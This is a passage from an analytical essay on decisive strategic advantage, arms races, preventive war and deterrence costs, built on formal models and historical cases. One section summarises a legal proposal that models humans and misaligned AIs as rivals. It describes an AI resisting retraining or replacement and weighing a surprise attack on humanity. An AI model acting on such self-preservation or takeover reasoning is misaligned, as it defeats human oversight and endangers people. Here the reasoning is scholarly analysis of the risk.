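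where *κ*, the rate of catch-up, is ln 2, or about 0.69. This comes to about 290 years. The chance that anyone has yet held a decisive lead reaches one half only after about 200 years.

Leads can also compound, for example when a better technology helps its owner invent the next one. If any gap tends to grow by half each year, the average wait falls below four years.

| What tends to happen to a gap | Average wait for a lead of 3 |
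|---|---|
| Half of it closes each year | About 290 years |
| Half of it closes every two years | About 36 years |
| It neither closes nor grows | 9 years |
| It grows by half each year | About 3.8 years |

The advances are equally random in every row, but the wait varies from four years to almost three centuries. Doubling the time needed to catch up cuts the wait to an eighth. Smaller modeling choices also matter. If each year's progress arrives in a single step, and nobody compares the two powers between steps, the chance of a decisive lead within ten years is about 51% instead of 68%. With catch-up, the average wait in that version is about 120 years.

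In the model, it is also hard to satisfy the argument's first two premises together, that decisive leads occur and that they fade. In the plain random walk, a decisive lead arrives quickly but does not reliably fade. A power that has just reached 3 is as likely to be further ahead next year as to have fallen back, and there is about a 66% chance that its rival will not draw level at any point in the next ten years. Such a leader has no particular reason to hurry. With rapid catch-up, leads fade, but decisive ones are rare and very short. If half of any gap closes each year, one side or the other is above the threshold for a total of about two weeks per century.

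Both premises can hold if progress sometimes comes in large jumps. In the model so far, every lead builds up from small advances, so a sudden gain of 6 is practically impossible. Suppose instead that one side makes a breakthrough worth 6 once every 50 years on average. Any such breakthrough carries that side past the threshold, so the average wait for a decisive lead can't be longer than 50 years, however fast the other side catches up. If the two were level beforehand and half the gap closes each year, the lead stays decisive for about a year. A forecast of recurring windows therefore needs evidence about how often large breakthroughs occur and how fast rivals recover from them, not just the observation that technology is unpredictable.

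### From a lead to an attack

A power that reaches the threshold is able to win, but it may not attack. Suppose the holder of each decisive lead attacks with probability *h*. After *n* such leads, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With *h* = 0.1, this is 65% after ten leads and passes 95% only after 29. It takes less than three centuries for 29 leads to occur if they arrive about every nine years, but more than eight thousand years if they arrive every 290 years.

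The chance of attack may also change from one lead to the next. If it starts at 10% and halves with each lead, perhaps because the powers learn to trust one another's restraint or find better ways to hide their forces, the chance that an attack ever happens is only about 19%, even over an unlimited future. When each decision is independent of the others, an attack is certain in the long run only if the chances, added up over all future leads, grow without limit. They do if the chance stays constant, however small it is, but not if it shrinks fast enough.

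Whether a leader attacks depends on what it gains from peace, which the calculation above includes only implicitly in *h*. In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, Krainin and Wiseman (2016) model countries that can bargain with complete information while their military strength varies randomly over time. How a country's strength varies depends on how much it consumes, which the bargaining partly determines. Krainin and Wiseman find that if countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads through the whole network of countries.

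This is the strongest formal support for the idea that random shifts must end in war, but it depends on countries being patient. Krainin and Wiseman find that when countries have limited patience, peace is easier to sustain if they have equal military strength or if some mechanism preserves existing inequalities.

The second condition means that even a very unequal world can be peaceful, as long as the strong don't expect to decline. Catch-up keeps rivals close to equality most of the time, which favors peace, but after a large breakthrough it guarantees that the leader's advantage will shrink, which gives the leader a reason to attack. Compounding leads could produce a lasting hierarchy in which nobody fights, although a rival about to fall behind permanently has good reason to attack before that happens.

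Krainin and Wiseman's result is about war, which can end without one power dominating the others. European states fought one another for centuries, and several powers survived each war. So random shifts could make war inevitable without making a singleton inevitable.

### Can a world of rivals last?

Recent writers on AI forums have nevertheless argued that a multipolar world is only a passing stage. For it to last, they say, hostile powers would have to go on arming against each other forever, through one technological revolution after another. Either no gap would ever become large enough to be decisive, or every power that gained a decisive lead would have to choose not to use it. In one version of the argument, an endless cold war is possible, but some form of unipolar order is much more stable. That order might come through conquest or through a treaty that gives a common authority control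 of the major weapons.

The argument is persuasive if the future is unlimited and the chance of an attack or a unifying treaty never falls below some fixed level. A multipolar world has to survive every new crisis, while a singleton, once it exists, may be able to prevent rivals from reappearing. But how long a multipolar world is likely to last depends on the yearly chance of such an attack or treaty. If that chance is 1%, a multipolar world has a 37% chance of lasting another century, and if it is 0.1%, a 90% chance. A singleton also might not last, since a central authority can split and its enforcers can turn on one another.

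Supporters of the argument also note that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and that only about seven now occupy the same territory. Skeptics reply that the system of independent states has proved durable. Fragmentation is a long-run trend too, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up. The German case shows that small states can merge into larger ones, but it is little help in predicting whether the last few great powers will.

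The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a version of the claim with a deadline. His 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, as UnHerd (2021) recounts, opened by predicting that, unless something unforeseeable happened, one of three things would occur before the end of the century: human life would end, civilization would collapse after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would unite the world. He expected the quarrel between the Soviet Union and the Western democracies to lead to atomic war once the Soviet Union had a large stock of bombs.

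Russell wanted the West to take advantage of the period when only the United States had the bomb. Commentators still dispute what he meant. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he proposed a conditional threat of war to prevent one, and that his own inaccurate accounts later made him look as if he had something to hide. Just after the news of the Soviet bomb, The Spectator (1949) insisted that there had never been the smallest danger of a preventive Western attack.

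By 2000, none of Russell's three outcomes had occurred. His forecast required a single government with a monopoly on the major weapons, and no government had anything like one. Some defenders say he was nearly right because the United States had no serious rival by then. But the United States could not have disarmed Russia or China without risking nuclear retaliation, so it did not have a DSA, and its predominance has since declined.

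One explanation for the failure of Russell's prediction is that military technology advanced more slowly than he expected. He had lived through decades of accelerating change and expected it to continue. In 2000, hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons, and nobody had a reliable defense against long-range missiles. If so, Russell's reasoning was sound but he overestimated the pace of progress, and the danger would return if progress sped up again.

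The other explanation is that Russell was wrong even about the technology he knew. He saw politicians on both sides talk about winning an atomic war and concluded that one of them would eventually start it. Leaders instead came to believe that nobody could win. The weapons made retaliation easy and disarming strikes hard, and the superpowers reinforced this in 1972 with a treaty that limited missile defenses. UnHerd offers several other possible reasons. One is that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a 1983 warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm, which would make the outcome partly a matter of luck.

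In the random-walk model, the average wait depends only on the ratio of the threshold to the size of the yearly changes. Halving the changes (the first explanation) lengthens the wait exactly as much as doubling the threshold (the second). Half a century without a decisive lead therefore can't show by itself which explanation is right, but the history of the period favors the second. Destructive power grew enormously after Russell wrote, as hydrogen bombs replaced much weaker atomic ones, and economists usually date the general slowdown in technology to the 1970s. More destructive bombs did little to help either side disarm the other, so weapons technology could advance a long way without bringing either side much closer to a DSA.

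The failure of one forecast is also limited evidence about how dangerous the period was. If the yearly chance of one of Russell's outcomes had been 3%, the world would have had a 22% chance of avoiding all of them for 50 years. If it had been 0.3%, the chance would have been 86%. Their absence therefore favors the lower figure by about four to one. This is enough to discredit Russell's near certainty, but it doesn't show that rivalry among nuclear powers is safe.

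## How much does it matter that goals conflict?

Russell expected war between powers with incompatible goals. How much such powers would gain by winning depends on what they disagree about.

Some conflicts are over resources that the two sides can divide, such as land, energy or the revenue from a strait. Each side wants more, but half is still worth having. Other conflicts are over things that can't be shared, such as a throne or the position of stronger power. A payment or a lottery may settle who gets the throne, but a power that values supremacy for its own sake gets nothing from a tie. Powers may also disagree about how the whole future should go. A government that wants to end slavery everywhere will not be satisfied with ending it only in its own half of the world.

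### How much better is everything than half?

Suppose Alder can have half of all resources for certain, or fight for all of them with a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. If value rises in proportion to resources, half is worth 0.5 and the fight is worth 0.7, so Alder fights. If value rises with the square root of resources, the fight is still worth 0.7, but half is worth √0.5, or about 0.707, so Alder barely prefers the compromise.

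Fighting also destroys resources. If a war destroys a fifth of them, fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to an Alder with proportional values. That is more than the 0.5 it gets from a sure half, so it still fights. To an Alder with square-root values, fighting is worth 0.7 × √0.8, or about 0.63, which is less than the 0.707 it gets from a sure half. The table shows how likely Alder must be to win before it prefers fighting to a sure half.

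| How value depends on resources | War destroys nothing | War destroys a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 50% | 62.5% |
| Square root | 71% | 79% |
| Tenth root | 93% | 95% |
| Only total control has any value | Any chance | Any chance |

The last row describes the power that wants supremacy for its own sake. Diminishing returns discourage the others from gambling, but attacking with a decisive lead carries little risk. With a 97% chance of winning, every version of Alder in the table prefers war to a half share.

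Alder might still accept a larger share instead. With square-root values and a 95% chance of winning, it would settle for about 90% of the resources. Diminishing returns also widen the bargaining range. If both sides had square-root values and the odds were 70 to 30 in Alder's favor, Alder would accept as little as 49% and Birch as little as 9%, so many divisions would satisfy both even if war cost nothing. If both had proportional values, only a split of exactly 70 to 30 would satisfy them.

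This caution depends on the loser keeping nothing. If the loser kept a tenth of the resources, fighting would be worth 0.7 × √0.9 + 0.3 × √0.1, or about 0.76, to an Alder with square-root values, and it would choose to fight rather than accept half.

Disagreement about the whole future changes the calculation again. Suppose that Alder thinks Birch does harm with whatever it controls, so that a world under Birch alone would be worth −*h* to Alder, and a half share for Birch does half as much harm. With proportional values, fighting now beats compromise by 0.2 × (1 + *h*). Raising *h* does not change the odds at which Alder would fight a war that did no damage, but at *h* = 1 Alder would accept twice as much damage to fight at 70% as it would at *h* = 0. With square-root values, compromise is only slightly better than fighting at *h* = 0, so even a mild objection to how Birch would run its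 half, with *h* above about 0.036, is enough to make Alder fight.

### Can fear be enough?

A power that wants nothing from its rival may still attack out of fear. *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), by the political scientist Charles Glaser, distinguishes security-seeking states from greedy ones. A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and would expand only to make itself safer. A greedy state would make sacrifices to expand for other reasons, such as wealth, prestige or ideology. The security dilemma is worse when states don't know each other's motives, because a security-seeking state that arms itself may convince its rival that it is greedy.

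Suppose Alder seeks only security, and Birch is about to gain a decisive lead. Independence is worth 1 to Alder and defeat 0. If Alder thinks there is a chance *g* that Birch will use its lead to defeat it, waiting is worth 1 − *g*. Attacking now has a 90% chance of removing the danger and otherwise ends in defeat. The fighting would lower Alder's payoff by 0.1 either way, so attacking is worth 0.8. Alder therefore attacks if *g* exceeds 20%. This means it can attack even when it thinks Birch is probably peaceful, and even if Birch wants nothing from it.

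Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, doubts that such tragedies are common. In his 1997 article *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*, he argued that genuine security seekers can usually recognize one another. Open domestic debate reveals much about a democracy's aims, and states can make gestures that a greedy state would have to sacrifice too much to imitate. On this view, when states keep fearing each other, it is usually because at least one of them really is greedy.

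Kydd's argument is strongest where motives are stable, but a government cannot guarantee its successors' motives. If each year of superiority brings a 5% chance of a government that would use it, the cumulative chance is 18.5% after four years and 22.6% after five. Alder would then tolerate a four-year lead but attack to prevent a five-year one. By contrast, if Alder knows that its rival is greedy, a shorter lead is more alarming because the rival has to act before the lead ends.

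A serious chance that goals will conflict later can be reason enough to attack if defeat would be bad enough and an early attack is likely enough to succeed.

### Does a leader who waits give away the future?

Some writers on AI forums argue that a power with a large but temporary lead has no good choice except to attack, because rivals that catch up will shape part of the future according to values the leader partly rejects. They make an exception for powers with similar values, such as the United States and the European Union. This exception fits the calculation above, since *h* is negative when Alder mostly approves of a rival's choices, which reduces the gain from victory.

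Critics reply that rivals who expect this have reason to attack first. The more Birch dislikes Alder's plans for the future, the worse the odds of success at which it would still attack. The engineer Eric Drexler argues similarly in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that a side that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing the race may see defeat as a threat to its existence and take extreme measures. His example is a nuclear explosion high above the rival's coast, which would burn out unprotected electronics, including data centers, without directly harming anyone. The attacker would be gambling that its rival would respond in kind rather than kill people. Drexler therefore thinks the prospect of one side becoming confident of victory is itself dangerous.

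How much this reply should worry Alder depends on how likely an early attack is. Suppose that with a completed lead, Alder would have a 90% chance of winning everything with little loss. If Birch attacks before then, each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys four-fifths of all resources. With proportional values, planning for conquest is worth 0.9 to Alder if Birch waits and 0.1 if it doesn't. Alder would then do better with a secure half if the chance of an early attack is above 50%, or above about 29% with square-root values.

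The reply is thus a strong objection to racing for a decisive lead, at least when a settlement would keep Birch from attacking. The objection is weaker once Alder has the lead, because the risk of provoking Birch is past its peak.

### Would abundance make conquest pointless?

Drexler also argues that very rapid growth could remove much of the motive for conquest. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. Fighting over them might seem silly, since cooperation would be a safer way for everyone to become much better off. His 2024 essay of the same title compares getting 50% of the enlarged total with getting 90%. From today's position, the difference looks small, and securing a substantial share matters more than enlarging it. World output has typically grown by around 3.5% a year, and at that rate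 a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years. The prospect of such an increase within the period that decision-makers plan for would be new.

Suppose that Alder and Birch each have half of today's resources, and that each doubling of what a power has is worth the same to it. If total resources grow a thousandfold, half of them would be about 10 doublings more than Alder has now, 90% would be about 10.8, and all of them would be about 11. Even if Alder could keep its present resources after a defeat, it would need a 91% chance of winning to prefer fighting for everything over settling for half.

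The result depends heavily on that value curve. With square-root values, growth multiplies the value of half and the value of everything by the same factor, about 32, so Alder still fights if its chance of winning is above roughly 70%. With proportional values, the threshold stays at 50%. Abundance therefore restrains powers whose interest in more resources falls steeply as they get richer. Many people are probably like that about their own consumption, but a government that wants its ideology to prevail everywhere may not be.

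Growth also can't put both rivals in charge or make each stronger than the other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) allow that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but they cite a paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal arguing that AI cannot end scarcity. They add that theorists since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. If abundance reaches Alder first, Birch may fear what Alder will do with its new wealth long before Birch receives any of it.

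### Humans and AI systems

The rivals might also be humans and AI systems that want different things. For example, an AI might want to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so no amount of resources would satisfy it. It might still keep the peace if some of its gains depended on humans surviving.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, build a legal proposal on this possibility. They consider AIs that pursue goals humans don't want, reason strategically, and are strong enough to threaten humanity but not strong enough to defeat it safely. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, and the first system has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or ignore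 it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. They assign these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side holds back (5,000 instead of 3,000) or attacks (1,000 instead of 0). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. That order reflects the assumption that attacking is better than having to defend.

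Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make AIs work for them, but would have to treat them better. If AIs get 1,500 for obeying and humans get 3,500, AIs prefer obedience to a mutual fight, and humans prefer exploitation to leaving AIs alone. But this arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give AIs the 1,000 they need and still keep the 3,000 humans would get by ignoring them. AIs would also doubt humans' promise to treat them better, because the better they kept it, the less humans would get.

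The proposal is instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to fight would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Ordinary trades, such as computing power in return for a vaccine design, are small enough for courts to enforce. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

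In Salib and Goldstein's model, giving AIs the rights to own property and make contracts makes peace each side's best choice, but only if it expects the other to keep the peace, so the reciprocal fear of surprise attack remains. They think that granting these rights early, while humans could still dominate AIs, would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions because humans would be giving something up.

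The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only for very patient players. If each trade is worth *d* times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a month, a player that discounts the future by 1% a year would prefer a successful surprise attack. A small chance that trade will soon end has the same effect. The payoffs are only illustrative, and players could be less patient if trades were more valuable, but if they are too impatient, no number of trades is enough.

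The model also fixes the attacker's payoff at 5,000 no matter how rich the two sides become. In reality, trade would increase what a victor could seize.

The gains from trade will last only if humans still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour should still pay an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve. An AI that could win a conflict with almost no losses would also have little reason to trade.

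Contract rights might also help AIs become that strong. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and would not give them rights to privacy or reproduction. They also argue that contract rights reduce risk overall, because conflict is practically certain without them and at worst they would delay it. This argument assumes the original game is a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that other games are possible. If humans and AIs would have left each other alone anyway, giving AIs the means to grow stronger could create a new danger.

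Other commentators object to treating humanity as a single player. Salib and Goldstein's own account of AI companies supports this objection, because a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A company might therefore start a conflict that humanity as a whole would avoid.

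## Why does peace cost so much when no one attacks?

Rivals that never fight may still spend heavily in case they do. According to a British memorandum that Jervis quotes, a railway to Seistan would have given Britain a defensive advantage or Russia an offensive one, depending on which country built it. If both built one, the advantages would cancel out and the money would still have been spent.

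How hard this waste is to avoid depends on what a power gains by building alone. Suppose that a line costs 2 and that a power loses 5 if only its rival has one. If a power gains 5 from being the only builder, before subtracting the cost of the line, each does better by building whatever the other does, and both end up 2 worse off than if neither had built. If the gain is just 1, building alone leaves a power 1 worse off, so each builds only because it expects the other to.

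### Spending for a share of the prize

Economists such as Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas study this kind of rivalry with contest models, in which each side's chance of winning a prize depends on how much everyone spends. Let the prize be worth *V*. If Alder spends *x* and its rivals together spend *y*, the simplest version gives Alder a chance of *x*/(*x* + *y*). It therefore expects

*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

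One more unit of spending raises Alder's expected winnings by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², so it stops spending when this equals 1. With *n* identical rivals, everyone spends the same amount and *y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Two rivals each spend 25% of the prize's value, or 50% in total. Five rivals each spend 16%, or 80% in total. Each rival's chance of winning is the same as if nobody had spent anything, but its expected net gain falls from 50% of the prize to 25% when there are two rivals, and from 20% to 4% when there are five.

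Spending also depends on how much a small advantage matters. Let Alder's chance of beating Birch be *x*ʳ/(*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ), where a higher *r* makes a gap in arms more decisive. Each side then spends *rV*/4.

| Decisiveness (*r*) | Chance of winning with twice the rival's arms | Share of the prize the two rivals spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |

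At *r* = 2, the rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. If *r* is higher, then by the formula each side would spend more than it expects to win, so no steady pair of budgets is an equilibrium.

Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that states in contest models don't choose whether to attack. Either a war always happens, or the prize changes hands automatically according to the balance of arms. These models therefore explain why states spend on arms, but not what keeps rivals from using those arms.

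### The price of deterrence

An armed peace lasts only because each side pays for enough arms to make attacking it unattractive. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that decide repeatedly how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack and can take territory, but they also help a state get its way in disputes. The states can agree to compete less, but if they disarm beyond a limit Fearon calls the war constraint, one of them will prefer war. The usual security dilemma depends on states being unsure of each other's motives. In Fearon's model, the cost of arms is enough to cause trouble, because a state that has to pay for them gets less out of peace and so is harder to deter.

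An example shows how this feedback works. Alder and Birch each have an income of 1 a year and care almost as much about the distant future as about today. Either can put a whole year's income into arms and attack. An attacker needs four times the defender's arms for an even chance, so if Birch spends *b* a year on arms and Alder attacks, Alder wins with probability 1/(1 + 4*b*). The victor never has to arm again, and its income rises permanently to 1.5 after subtracting the war's lasting costs. The loser gets nothing.

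If peace were worth the full 1 to Alder, Birch could deter an attack by spending 12.5% of its income. But Alder has to spend as much to deter Birch, which reduces the value of peace to 0.875. Birch then has to spend 17.9% to deter Alder. When Alder matches that, peace loses more of its value and Birch has to spend 20.7%. This feedback continues until both are spending 25%, twice the initial figure, and peace and attack are each worth 0.75 a year.

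The cost also depends on how easy it is to attack:

| Attacker's arms needed for an even chance | Share of income each side spends to keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 10 times the defender's | 5.9% |
| 5 times | 15.5% |
| 4 times | 25% |
| 3.5 times | No amount is enough |

In the last row, peace fails even though defense still has a large advantage. Any military budget big enough to deter an attack would leave the rivals so poor in peacetime that fighting would look better.

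This example simplifies the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, where Bressler, Trager and Dafoe build on Fearon's. They find that as long as peace holds, anything that makes attack easier leaves states worse off, because they have to spend more on deterrence. They cite Germany's rearmament, which raised military spending from 1% of national product in 1933 to 20% in 1938. Many German cities began rationing butter and meat in 1935. Friedrich Fromm, who headed the army's central administrative office, warned that completing the program without war would have dire economic consequences, because a large arms industry would suddenly lose its orders. The historian Adam Tooze concludes that war had become the logical consequence of the preparations. The case shows how an arms program can make peace harder to keep, but not that its cost alone caused the war, since Hitler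 was arming for conquest from the start.

### Could easier conquest make states better off?

Bressler and colleagues also find that once war is unavoidable, a larger offensive advantage can improve matters. One reason is that the size of an army then matters less than who attacks first, so states spend less on arms. In the contest model, suppose an attacker's arms count *m* times as much as a defender's, and each side is equally likely to be the attacker. Each side then spends *Vm*/(1 + *m*)², which is 25% of the prize when *m* = 1 but only 9% when *m* = 9.

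Wars are also shorter when offense has the advantage. Bressler and colleagues model a war as a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the ratio of offense's advantage to defense's. An average war takes two operations when neither side has an advantage, 1.1 when offense has a ten-to-one advantage, and 11 when defense does. They illustrate this with Napoleon, who invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. In 1812 he raised an army of 685,000 against Russia, where distance and poor farmland favored the defender, and lost most of it.

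A decisive war also ends the need to arm against the defeated rival. So states do best when defense is very strong, second best when offense is very strong, and worst in between, when they pay for large armies and any wars they fight are long. In 16th-century Japan, siege cannons and permanent armies let a few warlords conquer the rest, which ended more than a century of civil war and led to a long peace.

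This result challenges the assumption that a world of rivals is always better than conquest, but it holds only under narrow conditions. The model measures welfare by adding up what both sides get, so the victor's gain can outweigh the loser's destruction. It leaves out the danger that a bad regime will become entrenched once it has no rivals, and it does not apply where war would not be worth fighting even if victory were certain, as may be true between nuclear powers. Governments are also bad at recognizing when a war will be short. Bressler and colleagues list several invasions that leaders expected to be swift but that turned into years of attrition, including Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia in 1914 and Iraq's on Iran in 1980. They conclude that voluntary union would be better than conquest, since it ends the arms spending without a war.

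### Paying for a gap that may never open

Deterrence costs more when a rival could gain a lead later than when only current forces matter. In Fearon's 2011 model, two states build weapons one unit at a time, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many units as the defender. The states keep building until neither could win by adding one unit while the other stood still. If each has *a* units, they can stop once *a* + 1 is less than *ma*. One unit each is enough when *m* = 3, but they need three each when *m* = 1.5, and the number grows without limit as *m* approaches 1.

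The same reasoning applies to larger leaps. If a rival could add *g* units before anyone reacted, each side needs more than *g*/(*m* − 1) units. With *m* = 1.5, a possible leap of four units raises the requirement from three units to nine. Each state has to buy three times as many weapons because the leap is possible, even if it never comes and the two states stay equal the whole time. In the model the weapons last forever, so the states can eventually stop buying them, but they would have to continue if new technology kept making old weapons obsolete.

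Even a small chance of a decisive gap can justify heavy spending on protection. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that Alder will open such a gap and use it, and that defeat would cost Birch the equivalent of ten years' income. Full protection is then worth up to 20% of Birch's income every year. But there is a 67% chance that the danger would not have appeared in 20 years, and all that spending may then look foolish. Birch also can't know whether the gap will open in sensors, codebreaking or something nobody has thought of, so it may have to buy several kinds of protection, and Alder may fear the research that goes into them.

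Britain faced this problem in its naval race with Germany before the First World War. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed that older battleships, including Britain's own large fleet, lost much of their value. Germany could now hope to catch up by building ships of the new type. In 1909, British leaders feared that German yards were secretly building ahead of schedule. The fear turned out to be exaggerated, but it led the government, which had been debating whether to order four new battleships or six, to order eight.

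British naval spending rose from about £30 million a year in 1906 to about £50 million in 1914, while Germany's roughly doubled to a little over £20 million. When war began, Britain had about 20 battleships of the new type in service and Germany about 13. Germany had not overtaken Britain despite its spending, and Britain had spent even more to keep a lead it already had before the race. Not all of this spending was due to the rivalry, since Britain also had an empire and trade routes to protect.

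Britain and Germany did not have the same amount to lose. Jervis quotes the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, who said that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because Germans knew that the British navy could seize their colonies and trade. Still, Grey's point helps explain why the power with fewer ambitions may spend more. In Fearon's 2018 model, when one state comes to value territory more, the other tends to arm more. His 2011 model gives a similar result when a state that only wants security faces a greedy one. The greedy state has little reason to pay for an army that it won't be able to use, while its rival has to arm enough to deter an attack.

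### Costs outside the defense budget

States also hold land they would not otherwise want for the sake of security. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found "a new sphere which we have got to guard" to protect the approaches to India. Each new acquisition needed protection too, so the approaches kept moving farther from India.

A declining power may also restrict trade to slow a rising rival, at some cost to both. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) describe a case in which the rising power instead keeps up its own trade barrier to reduce what the declining power could gain by fighting. This barrier does not slow the shift in power.

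In the earlier example of a leader about to lose its lead, attacking was worth 8 to Alder (expected winnings of 9, minus 1 for the cost of war), and peace was worth at most 4.6 if Birch made all the demands once it was strong. Now suppose the revenue comes from trade, Birch keeps a trade barrier that halves it, and a war would make the barrier permanent. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 9 − 1 = 3.5 to Alder. Peace is worth more, 3.6, even if Birch gives Alder nothing this year, because Birch will open its market next year, when the danger has passed. Birch therefore avoids a war by giving up half of one year's revenue.

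This method depends heavily on the assumption that war would freeze the barrier, or at least make open trade much less likely afterwards. That is plausible for a trade war, the kind of war Liu and Wen mainly have in mind. But a conquering army could remove the barrier and take the full revenue, so the method offers much less protection against a rival with a DSA.

Liu and Wen apply their model to the United States and China. They argue that trade barriers restrained the United States until China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and that removing them helped cause the trade war of 2018. More than 16 years separate the two events, so the timing fits only loosely, and barriers often survive for reasons unrelated to security, such as lobbying by domestic producers. The case illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence that governments keep barriers for this purpose.

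### How much of the spending is waste?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), estimates world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, the highest figure it has recorded. That is 2.5% of world output, or $352 per person. Spending rose for the 11th year in a row and was 41% higher than in 2016, after inflation.

Some of this spending paid for war. Russia spent an estimated $190 billion and Ukraine $84 billion, together more than 9% of the total. Ukraine's spending equaled 40% of its national output. Other spending had little to do with rivalry between states. Nigeria's, for example, rose by 55% in a year when it was fighting insurgents. The total also leaves out costs such as lost trade, so it is at best a rough measure of what armed peace costs.

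A burden of 2.5% is small compared with the contest model's results. If the world consisted of two equal blocs and *r* were 1, that burden would imply a prize worth only 5% of world output a year. Perhaps most governments don't think they are competing for anything like total control. Or they may think extra arms add little to their chance of winning, which is plausible for countries that already have a secure nuclear deterrent. If *r* were 0.1, so that doubling one's arms raised the chance of winning from 50% to just 52%, the same spending would imply a prize worth half of world output a year. A technology that made small leads decisive could therefore raise military spending a great deal even if the powers' aims stayed the same.

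Spending may make sense for each state even if it is wasteful for the two together. In the basic contest, Alder and Birch each expect a net gain of 25% of the prize. If both halved their spending, each would expect 37.5%. If only Birch halved its spending, its chance of winning would fall to one in three and its net gain to about 21%. The two states can therefore get the saving only by cutting together, for example through arms control.

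If rival powers can attack each other, they can safely cut their spending only so far, even when they cut together. In the contest model, two rivals could cut their spending to almost nothing and keep the same chances. In the example of armed peace, each needs to spend 25% of its income, and if they agreed to spend only 20%, both would do better to attack. Only spending above the required minimum is waste that an agreement could safely remove. That minimum is higher when attack is easier or a sudden lead is possible, so a budget that was wasteful in one period may be barely enough in another.

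Whether deterrence is worth its price depends on how likely war would be without it. If a major war would cost two years' world output, spending 2.5% of world output a year on the military pays for itself when it reduces the yearly chance of such a war by more than 1.25 percentage points. This calculation compares all military spending with none, so it doesn't show that the last hundred billion dollars make anyone safer.

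Military research has also produced useful technology. The American armed forces paid for GPS and for the network from which the internet grew. However, the net benefit is only what the money achieved beyond what it would have achieved in civilian research, which nobody can observe. Much military spending also goes to wages, fuel and ammunition, which produce few inventions.

Some military spending both deters attack and invites it. Much of the recent growth in South Korea's $47.8 billion military budget has gone to a system that, according to SIPRI, consists of missile defense, preemptive strike and retaliation. The ability to retaliate makes a North Korean attack less attractive. The ability to strike preemptively may do so too, but it also gives North Korea a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

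## Do more than two powers restrain an attacker?

When there are more than two powers, an attacker has to consider what the others will do, and a lead over one rival may not be a lead over all of them.

Suppose each power's strength is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. With two powers, the stronger leads the weaker by 1.13 standard deviations on average. As the number of powers grows, the strongest is more likely to have a close competitor, but it is also more likely that another power is far behind the strongest.

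| Number of powers | Average lead over the second strongest | Average lead over the weakest | Chance of leading everyone by at least 2 | Chance of leading someone by at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 3.08 | 1% | 92% |

If a lead of 2 is enough for conquest, a DSA is about 14 times rarer with ten powers than with two, but the strongest power could almost always conquer at least one rival. It may then use the loser's resources against the next rival, so a lead over one power can grow into a lead over all.

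The strongest power's lead over the second shrinks as powers are added, but this also depends on assuming that strengths follow a normal distribution, in which extreme strength is very rare. If strengths follow an exponential distribution instead, the strongest leads the second by one standard deviation on average, however many powers there are. A world in which progress comes in rare, large jumps may be closer to the exponential case, where extra powers offer little protection unless they act together.

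### Coalitions and bystanders

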